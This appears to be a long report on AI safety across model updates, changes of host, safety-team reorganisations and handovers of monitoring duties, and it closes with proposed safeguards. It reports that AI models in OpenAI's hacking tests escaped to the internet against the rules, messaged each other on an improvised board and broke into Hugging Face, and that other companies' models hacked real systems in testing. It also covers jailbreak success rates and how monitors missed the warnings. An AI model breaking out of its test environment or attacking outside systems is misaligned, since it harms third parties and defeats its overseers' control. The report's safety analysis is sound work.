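Researchers can give the same safety test to an old version of a model and its successor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) did this for nine product families, using 40 scenarios that test whether an AI agent breaks rules to reach its goal. The newer version did better in five families and worse in four. The violation rate rose most for Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points), and neither increase is likely to be due to chance. Nine families are too few to estimate how often updates make models less safe. If these were a random sample, the true share of updates that do so could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

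The result can also depend on which attacks the testers try. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight models from four families and found that attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Text-only attacks succeeded 4 percentage points less often against the newer GPT model than against the older one, but attacks that combined text with other media succeeded 18 points more often. A team that tested only text would have concluded that the update was an improvement. Claude's answers remained the least harmful overall, even though attacks on it had become more successful.

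Recent coding agents have improved more consistently. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran each task four times with each version of three models. Of 719 task set-ups, 227 compromised Claude Opus 4.6 at least once but never Opus 4.8, while seven compromised only Opus 4.8. For two versions of Qwen, the figures were 310 and five out of 812. GPT improved less. In the set-ups that compromised both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 at least once, the average share of compromised runs fell from 93.6% to 89.0%.

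Comparing only the oldest and newest versions can hide a decline in between. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used a program that evolves new attacks against each generation of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. Each model had only three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Gemma 3 did worst in every run. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the security of code written by three Chinese model families. The gap between how often the code worked and how often it was secure widened in the middle versions and narrowed again in the newest, though the widening appeared only with 50 samples per task.

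The Gemma study also suggests that old tests can mislead companies that reuse them. Attacks evolved against one generation of Gemma worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A safety team that saved its successful attacks on Gemma 2 and tried them on Gemma 3 would have seen nearly all of them fail, even though Gemma 3 was probably easier to attack. The stored answers in the invented example of the old threshold had the same weakness.

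An update can change which model in a family is the safer choice. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, where lower is better. Between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0, the larger Pro model improved from 1.94 to 1.46 and the smaller Flash model from 1.71 to 1.53. A customer who had chosen Flash because it was less sycophantic would have a slight reason to switch to Pro after the update.

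Real conversations are a more natural test but harder to interpret. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed 14,420 health conversations in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The share rated high-risk rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and in Nigeria it rose from 4.6% to 30.4%. However, newer models served later conversations, and people may have brought more serious problems to ChatGPT as they came to trust it. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of what people asked, researchers would have to give every version the same questions.

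None of these studies shows that failures cluster just after an update. A less safe version will presumably stay less safe until the company fixes or replaces it. The rate ratio for a seven-day window would then be close to 1, as with a lasting decline after a takeover.

### The same model from different hosts

Customers who change hosts may get different behaviour even if they keep the same model. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service does not have that filter. Hosts can also store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, which can affect its answers. According to *Silent Updates*, only one of seven hosts, Together AI, discloses the precision it uses for each model. A customer who moved OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b from Together AI to Groq could not find out whether the precision had changed.

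The same model can also retire on different dates on different services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days longer. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for about another eleven months. Someone may have been monitoring these models throughout, but outsiders cannot tell from the retirement dates whether it was the developer or the host. A safety researcher who found a new way to misuse Claude 3 Haiku in June 2026 might reasonably have assumed that the model was no longer available.

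The differences can be far larger with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from, often in countries where the developers do not sell. It identifies 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tests three in detail. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

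Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to specially chosen questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed this check, though that doesn't prove fraud because fingerprinting is probabilistic. Resellers' harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety study that used a reseller could make the official model look safer or more dangerous than it is. These resellers are a poor guide to established hosts such as Amazon or Microsoft, but they show that a familiar model name is weak evidence of what a new supplier is providing.

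### When the data change and the model does not

A model can also lose accuracy because the data it receives changes. Hospitals use programs that estimate a patient's risk of illness from medical records, and these programs depend on the records keeping the same form. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* trained one on patient data up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke, then tracked its accuracy each month. Accuracy fell gradually, then quickly between October and December 2015, just after American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10.

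Heart failure was 428 in the old codes and is I50 in the new ones. A program that has learned to look for 428 will miss a patient's heart failure unless somebody translates the new code correctly. Anyone who tracked only the version of the prediction program would have seen no change in October 2015, when the new codes took effect. Replacing a whole record system is a broader change that can cause the same trouble, because it may also alter the names and units of measurements and when each result appears.

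Most evidence of this kind comes from research datasets. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that programs may behave differently in daily use, partly because live records do not feed into them in quite the same way. It describes monthly checks on two programs in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one predicting hospital readmission and the other suicidal behaviour. These checks require knowing what later happened to each patient, and even the hospital can miss some outcomes, such as readmission elsewhere. A company whose chatbot gives general advice usually doesn't learn what happened to the people who followed it.

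### The Pentagon's switch from Claude

In early 2026, the US government forced many of its agencies to change AI supplier. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department gave itself six months to stop using Claude, which its staff relied on in Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and managing operations.

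Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that by September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

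The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) describes the department's trial of replacement models. The trial began three days after the blacklisting and involved 25 heavy users of AI in five regional commands. An official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that users got better results by adapting their prompts to each model. The official would not share any scores but said the department might publish its final evaluation, which it does not seem to have done.

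Instead, the public has mostly Michael's account. He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the switch as a success. His remarks also concern what users like, which is a poor measure of safety. For example, OpenAI's users had seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

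Installing a replacement for Claude at the Pentagon was probably easier than adjusting to it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude for the military, as saying that swapping models is simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, was more worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Ferrario and Hatherley make a similar argument about updates. No published figures show whether Kahn's prediction came true.

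On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, and State Department staff who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to choose another model. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the department's chatbot went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, thirteen months earlier than Claude's. A diplomat who asked about an election held in late 2024 could have received a worse answer after the switch. The Treasury and the federal housing finance agency also stopped using Claude, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

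These switches would suit a study of handovers unusually well. The agencies dropped Claude because of a dispute over contract terms, not because it had been failing, so reverse causation is less of a concern than usual. They also switched at different times, so researchers could compare them somewhat as in a stepped-wedge trial, though the order was not random. The study would need each agency's count of serious errors before and after its switch, and no agency appears to have published those counts.

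## Reorganised safety teams and divided monitoring duties at AI companies

The agencies that dropped Claude had a presidential order and a deadline, so outsiders know roughly when those handovers took place. AI companies reorganise their own safety teams with much less notice. OpenAI has the longest public record of such changes. In July 2026, news that it was merging its safety and research teams came out the same week its models attacked another company. OpenAI's staff had been missing signs of trouble since May, so the failure is less clearly tied to the handover than the timing suggests.

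### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

The table lists eight changes from May 2024 to July 2026, about one every three and a half months.

| When | What changed | Who took over |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team | John Schulman led alignment work until he left in August |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry moved from head of Preparedness to research on reasoning | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily work |
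| October 2024 | Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team | Other teams |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, who had led safety systems, left | Johannes Heidecke |
| April 2025 | Candela's move to another job at OpenAI became public | Several teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved the Mission Alignment team | Its leader said the research was "wrapping up" |
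| July 2026 | Heidecke's exit became public, and OpenAI merged safety into research | Mia Glaese over both, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbanded Preparedness, which it denies | A lead for each type of risk, reporting to Jain |

Only some of these people had been overseeing current systems. The Superalignment team studied how to control future AI much more capable than people. Lawfare reports that OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing resources, then dissolved it almost as soon as its leaders left. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Losing such research might make later models less safe, but it would not stop alerts about ChatGPT. Mission Alignment was also not closely involved in daily monitoring. Tech Brew (2026) describes it as a team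 of seven, created to keep the company true to its founding mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August.

Heidecke's job was closer to the oversight of working models. It included alignment and the tests for dangerous abilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Stan also reports that the reorganisation was the second in less than two years to place OpenAI's safety organisation under a research leader.

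Less senior staff left too. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Some of the leaders' moves are hard to date because the first news story is an unreliable guide to when they happened. OpenAI did not publicly announce Mądry's or Candela's change of job, and Candela had been in his new one for about three weeks when he mentioned it on LinkedIn. Chloé Bakalar, the company's only dedicated ethicist, left quietly in July 2026, and the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that she has no replacement.

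Less is public about changes at other companies, perhaps because journalists write more about OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Safeguards Research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. ABC15 reports that he described the world as "in peril" in a public letter and suggested that the company struggled to let its principles guide its actions. It is unclear whether xAI had set up the monitoring team it promised in May 2025 by the time Grok failed again that July.

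### Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, writes that, according to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

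OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. It is also unclear how much changed in July, because OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared its preparedness work. The team's name is less useful for judging oversight than knowing whether the risk leads still review the same evidence together and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for comparing their findings.

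The dispute has already affected a public record of AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. Its machine-written entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), lists the reported disbanding itself and states it as fact. Anyone who used such entries to test whether failures follow reorganisations would find a link partly because some of the entries counted as failures are reorganisations.

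### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems by giving them hacking problems in an isolated environment, without some of the usual safeguards. In July 2026, models working on these problems reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to compare the timing of the incident with that of the merger of the safety and research teams.

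| Date | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A model used an improvised message board, and models reached the internet against the rules | An internal team | Incident leaders still did not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity on the internal network | On-call response staff | They traced it to the hacking tests and advised that the tests need not stop |
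| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal system | Incident responders | They took the system offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaked | Apparently nobody | None |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
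| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking OpenAI's models to the attack | Responders, then company leaders | They blocked the tests completely and informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, but OpenAI was slow to suspect its own involvement. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe.

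News of Heidecke's exit and the merger came out on 10 July, 45 days into the 54 between the first sighting and the shutdown. Staff had already missed the signs in May and decided not to stop the tests in June, so the merger cannot explain either. The incident is also unlikely to have caused the merger, because OpenAI did not learn that its models had attacked Hugging Face until ten days after the news of the merger.

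There is no obvious link between the merger and the speed of the response after 10 July, though one is possible in principle. The merger changed who managed the safety teams, but the alerts went to security responders. OpenAI's account suggests a simpler explanation, that the programs that check its models' written reasoning had mostly covered its own staff's use of coding agents and not research tests like these. OpenAI says the monitor it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after studying the incident closely and knowing what the monitor had to find.

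Someone who knew only the dates of the merger and the attack would still count this failure as falling within a seven-day transition window. Longer windows can include failures by chance because the company reorganises so often. If each change in the first table were given a window of three calendar months, starting with the month listed there, the windows would cover 16 of the 27 months from May 2024 to July 2026. A failure on a random date would then have about a 59% chance of falling inside one. The attack falls inside one of these windows, but the sighting in late May, which was an earlier chance to prevent it, does not.

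Earlier departures might have contributed to the failure. A company that lost many of its safety staff in 2024 may have had fewer people in 2026 who would recognise a model's odd behaviour as dangerous. OpenAI's report includes no test of this idea. If it is right, the departures caused a lasting decline, as a takeover can, and failures would not cluster in the weeks after each departure.

### Who could have stopped the tests

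Information about the models' behaviour did not reach everyone at OpenAI who needed it. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff came across it again in June. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the messages between models meant. Responders therefore treated the break-in on 5 July as a security fault to repair, and testing resumed two days later.

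It may also have been unclear who had the authority to stop the tests. In June, the on-call staff "advised" that the tests did not need to stop, which leaves open who would have decided if they had advised stopping. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or end such work and which teams must take part. Staff who receive the most serious alerts can now end an experiment, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The activity in June was real, so such a rule should have led to a pause.

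A shift change among the on-call staff might have contributed to the warnings being lost, as one did at Texas City, but OpenAI does not mention one. Outsiders can do little to check, because the only account of what staff saw in May and June comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published an independent analysis of the models' behaviour, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

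Similar failures at other companies are another reason to doubt that the merger mattered much. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. More capable models and tests with fewer safeguards could explain the failures at all three companies. The disclosures may have come so close together partly because the attack on Hugging Face gave other developers a reason to search their own records.

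Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Public accounts of AI failures rarely include the total number of runs, but this total is hard to use. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the runs covered. Without dates, nobody outside the company can compare the runs that followed a change with the rest.

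Responsibility for monitoring was also divided in Anthropic's incidents, because they took place in the computer environments of outside organisations. Anthropic's released models come with filters that check what users send, but some outside testers use unreleased models with weaker protection against hacking, so more depends on the testers' own precautions. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked all such testers to commit to a set of best practices. To close an oversight gap, Anthropic and the testers also have to agree on who watches each test and who can end it.

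### Eleven months without a biological-risk filter

OpenAI staff saw warnings and did not act on them in time, but the gap Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report produced no warnings. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and judge the answers. It also runs filters, called classifiers, that should block help with making biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on the contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

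A software setting caused the gap. Anthropic had intended it only for internal use, but it also applied to the contractors' platforms. It switched off the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. The usual records did not include this traffic, so anyone looking at them would have found nothing wrong.

Screening the contractors might have been a second safeguard, but Anthropic had left that to the vendors. It now says many vendors could not have kept out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Before April 2026, someone who wanted to misuse the models could probably have got a job testing them.

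The Next Web does not say how Anthropic discovered the gap. The month the gap ended, an outside tip alerted the company to another problem on these platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The tip may have led staff to examine the platforms more closely, but that is a guess. The contractors' way in had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it, so its staff evidently had the power to act once they knew.

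Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms during the eleven months for signs of harm. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people whose job was to provoke dangerous answers, and 62 came from other users. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful uses. The result is somewhat reassuring, but how much depends on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag.

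Whether this gap involved a handover depends on the definition used. It began when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, which puts its start inside a seven-day window after a new model version. But no departing employee took vital knowledge away, and no team lost a duty it had been carrying out. The filters had never covered the contractors, so the safeguard was incomplete from the start, much like OpenAI's testing, which lacked a test for sycophancy. Even a perfect briefing between outgoing and incoming staff would have passed on the mistaken belief that the filters covered the contractors.

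Anthropic also missed the gap in a scheduled review, its first risk report, which it published in February 2026, nine months into the gap. It had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment for that period from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Comparing companies by the number of oversight gaps they have admitted would therefore tend to favour the secretive ones.

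### One safety team or many

Another OpenAI employee, David Robinson, quit in October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he made a broader criticism of OpenAI, arguing that it had succeeded by trial and error and that this was no longer safe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI developers to plan slowly and use several layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

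OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures concern better safeguards, while Robinson's main complaint was the pace of launches. However, OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, so it was willing to hold back at least one release.

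Robinson's account deserves serious attention because he knew the launch process from the inside. But people who think their employer is careful seldom publish an essay saying so when they leave, so resignations give a one-sided picture. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, criticised both companies. Fortune (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". If Robinson and Coxon are right, the pressure to move quickly is constant, and extra care around handovers would address only part of the danger.

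Neither of them was mainly arguing about how to organise safety staff. The usual case for a central team is that somebody needs a complete picture. Constantin makes this point about Preparedness, where the reported split left no single team with one. The Hugging Face incident shows why this matters, because the sighting in May and the alerts in June and July were easier to dismiss separately than they would have been together. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security.

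A separate team may also find it easier to object to a launch. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* argues that an independent team can be a counterweight to the people whose job is to make models more capable. Since July, Glaese has been responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI. This may help her slow a project early, but she also has to settle conflicts between the two herself.

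While she was still OpenAI's ethics lead, Bakalar told a conference that ethics was "everyone's responsibility" and that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral centre. Researchers who build a model know things about it that a separate team might learn too late. Spreading responsibility for ethics also makes a company less vulnerable to losing a few people, whereas Superalignment did not outlast the departure of its two leaders. The danger is that everyone assumes someone else is acting, as may have happened when Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 e-mails.

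The Hugging Face incident does not prove that a central team is better. Even on the Financial Times' account, Preparedness still existed in May, June and most of July, and it did not prevent the attack. But its job was to assess what models could do. The alerts went to other people, and a central team can only connect warnings it receives.

OpenAI now seems to be combining the two approaches. Specialists assess the risks in their own fields, while the company says it is centralising its response to incidents. This division is sensible because judging whether a model could help make a virus takes different knowledge from deciding at night whether to stop a test. But it still depends on specialists passing on oddities that do not yet look like incidents. A model's note on an improvised message board in May might have seemed like such an oddity.

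## Safeguards for changing deployed AI systems and the people who watch them

After their failures, OpenAI and Anthropic promised broader tests, more gradual releases and clearer rules about who can stop an experiment. Some safeguards make a change less likely to cause harm, and others keep someone with the power to act watching while the change happens. Nobody seems to have tested either kind in a trial that counted safety failures in deployed AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from other fields or from engineers' experience.

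| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot | Engineering practice | The customer goes without the fixes in newer versions |
| Old and new versions side by side | Experiment with simulated robots | Extra computing, and a later launch |
| Staged rollout | Engineering practice | Most users wait for any safety fix |
| Waiting period | Engineering practice | The same |
| Rollback | Engineering practice; the same robot experiment | The old version's faults return |
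| Recalibrating monitors before the switch | Argument only | Reviewers' time, and a later launch |
| Named owner for every alert | Argument only | Cover at nights and weekends |
| Overlap between outgoing and incoming staff | Practice in air traffic control | Two people paid for one job |
| Written handover that the receiver repeats back | Before-and-after study in hospitals; trials found no clear benefit to patients | Time, training and supervision |
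| Risk review before a reorganisation | Practice in chemical plants | A slower reorganisation |

### Preparing for a new version

A company that requests a supplier's model by an alias gets new versions whenever the supplier chooses. If it pins a snapshot instead, it can test the next version first and schedule the switch for a day when the right people are at work.

When a company pins a model version, the supplier may still change the filters or system prompt around it, and will eventually retire that version. If the company has skipped several newer versions by then, it will have more differences to check at once when it upgrades.

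Before the switch, the company can run both versions side by side, which engineers call a shadow deployment. Software copies some live requests to the new version, and reviewers compare its answers with the old version's. Users receive only the old version's answers, so the new ones cannot hurt them. In a long conversation, however, each user message responds to what the old version wrote, so reviewers could easily miss flattery by the new version that builds up over many turns. If the system is an agent that sends e-mails or makes payments, the new version also needs a simulated environment so that it doesn't repeat the old version's actions.

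Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried a full sequence of safeguards on simulated robots that handle objects. Each new version of a skill first had to pass four checks:

- whether the rest of the software could still use it
- whether existing safety rules still constrained it
- whether it behaved acceptably
- whether the robot could still stop or recover

It then ran in an isolated test environment, in shadow mode and finally live, with monitoring and the option to roll back. The researchers put the robots through six rounds of upgrades and repeated the experiment 15 times with different random starting points.

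When Qin and colleagues simply installed each new version, unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round, compared with none under the full sequence. The robots completed slightly fewer tasks with the full sequence, 67.4% against 72.9%. Shadow running also revealed faults that the isolated tests had missed, and Qin and colleagues put their share at 40%. However, they designed both the checks and the faulty upgrades, and the faults were largely the kinds the checks were built to detect. A language model can fail in ways that nobody thought to check, so a company should not expect the same sequence to prevent every failure.

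The monitor also needs to be prepared for the new model. In the earlier invented example, the monitor caught 84% of the old model's harmful answers but only 50% of the new model's at the same alarm threshold. Staff could have discovered this before the switch by testing the monitor on harmful answers collected from the new model. They could then have adjusted the threshold and checked whether reviewers could handle the resulting alarms.

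Testers can estimate a detection rate near 84% to within five percentage points from about 200 harmful answers. But if one answer in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about two million answers in ordinary traffic to find 200, so they have to provoke harmful answers instead. They need new attacks to do this, because attacks that worked on one generation of Google's Gemma models mostly failed on another. Provoked answers may differ from the harmful answers that ordinary users get, so staff should check the threshold again after launch.

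### What a staged rollout can miss

In a staged rollout, a company releases the new version to perhaps 1% of users, checks for problems, and then widens the release. The rarer a harm is, the less the company learns about it from the small release.

Suppose the new version causes a particular harm in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that a single conversation goes well is 0.9999, so the chance that 10,000 in a row go well is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A trial of that size would therefore miss the harm more than a third of the time. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs n conversations without harm, where

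0.9999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

A good shortcut is to divide three by the rate. The table shows the results for a service that handles a million conversations a day and uses the new version for 1% of them.

| How often the harm occurs | Chance that 10,000 conversations miss it | Clean conversations needed | Days needed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 3,000 | 0.3 |
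| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 | 300 |

These figures assume that somebody notices every harm. If monitors catch only half, the company needs twice as many conversations, and if they catch none, no number is enough. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o went well because it measured whether users liked the answers, and testing it on more users would probably have given the same result.

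The calculation also treats conversations as independent. Thirty thousand conversations with adults asking about software provide little evidence about conversations with teenagers asking about self-harm, so the mix of users matters as well as the number of conversations.

Companies often need to compare two versions that both cause some harm. If the old version causes a harm once in 10,000 conversations and the new one twice, a standard test needs about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rare harms, a staged rollout is therefore better at limiting damage than at proving safety. With a harm rate of one in 10,000, three days at 1% of traffic would produce about three harmful conversations, compared with about 300 in the same period after an immediate full launch.

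### Waiting, safety fixes and rollback

A waiting period between stages gives slow problems time to appear. A week might have been long enough to catch the flattery, which OpenAI recognised in about three days, but it would have been too short for Anthropic's misrouted requests, which took about three weeks to recognise.

Waiting can also lead to deaths or injuries when the new version is safer. Suppose an update removes a harm that the old version causes once in 10,000 conversations, on the same service with a million conversations a day. If the update handles only 1% of conversations for the first three days, the old version causes about 297 harms that an immediate launch would have prevented.

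Suppose the update might also contain an unknown fault that would harm 1,000 people a day for three days before the company noticed it. If the company noticed it equally fast in the trial, the fault would harm about 30 people instead of 3,000. Waiting would then prevent more harm than it caused only if the chance of such a fault was above 10% (297 ÷ 2,970).

A company can avoid part of this dilemma by separating urgent fixes from general improvements. It can switch off a dangerous feature or tighten a filter at once, then release the new model slowly. OpenAI did something similar when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt before starting the rollback. But an urgent fix is also a change, and staff often write it when tired and short of information, so it still needs a quick test and somebody to watch its effects.

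A rollback has to be prepared in advance. The old version must still be available and safe, and at Knight Capital it was not safe. Agents with memory are harder to roll back than simple chatbots because the old version may not be able to read what the new one has stored. In the robot experiment, rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases where a version went wrong after activation.

A company that restores an old model also has to restore the monitor's old settings. In the threshold example, the company could lower the alarm threshold from 1 to 0 to suit the new model. If it then restored the old model but forgot to reset the threshold, the monitor would catch about 98% of harmful answers but raise seven times as many false alarms as before. Reviewers would have the most unnecessary work just after an incident.

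### Owners, overlap and repeating back

Giving each alert a named owner should make it less likely that everyone ignores a warning, as Knight Capital's staff did. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should give AI systems more autonomy only if each safety property has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a "clearly assigned escalation owner". The paper makes a design argument and reports no trial.

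The owner should be a role on a rota, with a deputy, because a named person may leave. The company can test this by sending a fake alert without warning and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. It also argues that human intervention gives limited protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. The owner therefore needs to know in advance which action is safe.

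Overlap lets the newcomer ask questions while the old staff are still there. Encouragingly, air traffic controllers did not make errors more often just after taking over than they did later. But all of them were supposed to overlap briefly with a colleague, so the data cannot show how much the overlap helped.

For an AI safety team, the overlap would have to last days or weeks, because some alerts are rare. The newcomer could handle practice alerts while the departing person watches. Two weeks of overlap for a team of five takes ten weeks of staff time. Overlap is also impossible when somebody resigns to join a competitor and loses access the same day, so a company should not depend on it.

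A written handover can still be used after the departing person has left, and having the receiver repeat it back shows whether she understood it. The best evidence for these practices comes from I-PASS, a hospital handover program, although its trials found no clear benefit to patients.

### A record for handing over a monitoring duty

The following record adapts three parts of I-PASS, a method for hospital handovers: the summary of the patient's state, the plans for what might go wrong, and the step in which the receiver repeats the information back. The other fields cover information that hospital handovers do not need, such as model versions and alarm thresholds. The examples describe an invented customer-service chatbot.

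| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact snapshot, system prompt, filters and host | Snapshot of 3 March, prompt 12, the supplier's standard filter |
| Transfer | Who hands over, who receives, and when | Ana to Ben, Monday at 10:00 |
| Current state | Stable, unstable or likely to get worse | Likely to get worse, because the model is new since Friday |
| Open problems | Unexplained behaviour, even if it seems harmless | Three answers mentioned another customer's order |
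| Alerts | Threshold, owner, deputy, and the version used to set the threshold | Self-harm alert: 0.7, Ben, then Carla; set on the previous snapshot |
| Exceptions | Muted alerts and temporary thresholds, with an end date | Refund alert at 0.9 for a test that ends on Wednesday |
| Blind spots | Users or traffic that the monitor does not cover | Staff test accounts bypass the filter |
| Power to act | Who can pause or roll back, and when they last tested their access | Ben, this morning |
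| Rollback | Which version to restore, its monitor settings and its known faults | Snapshot of 9 January, threshold 0.8; lacks a February privacy fix |
| Plans | What to do if a likely problem occurs | If another order leaks, switch off order searches |
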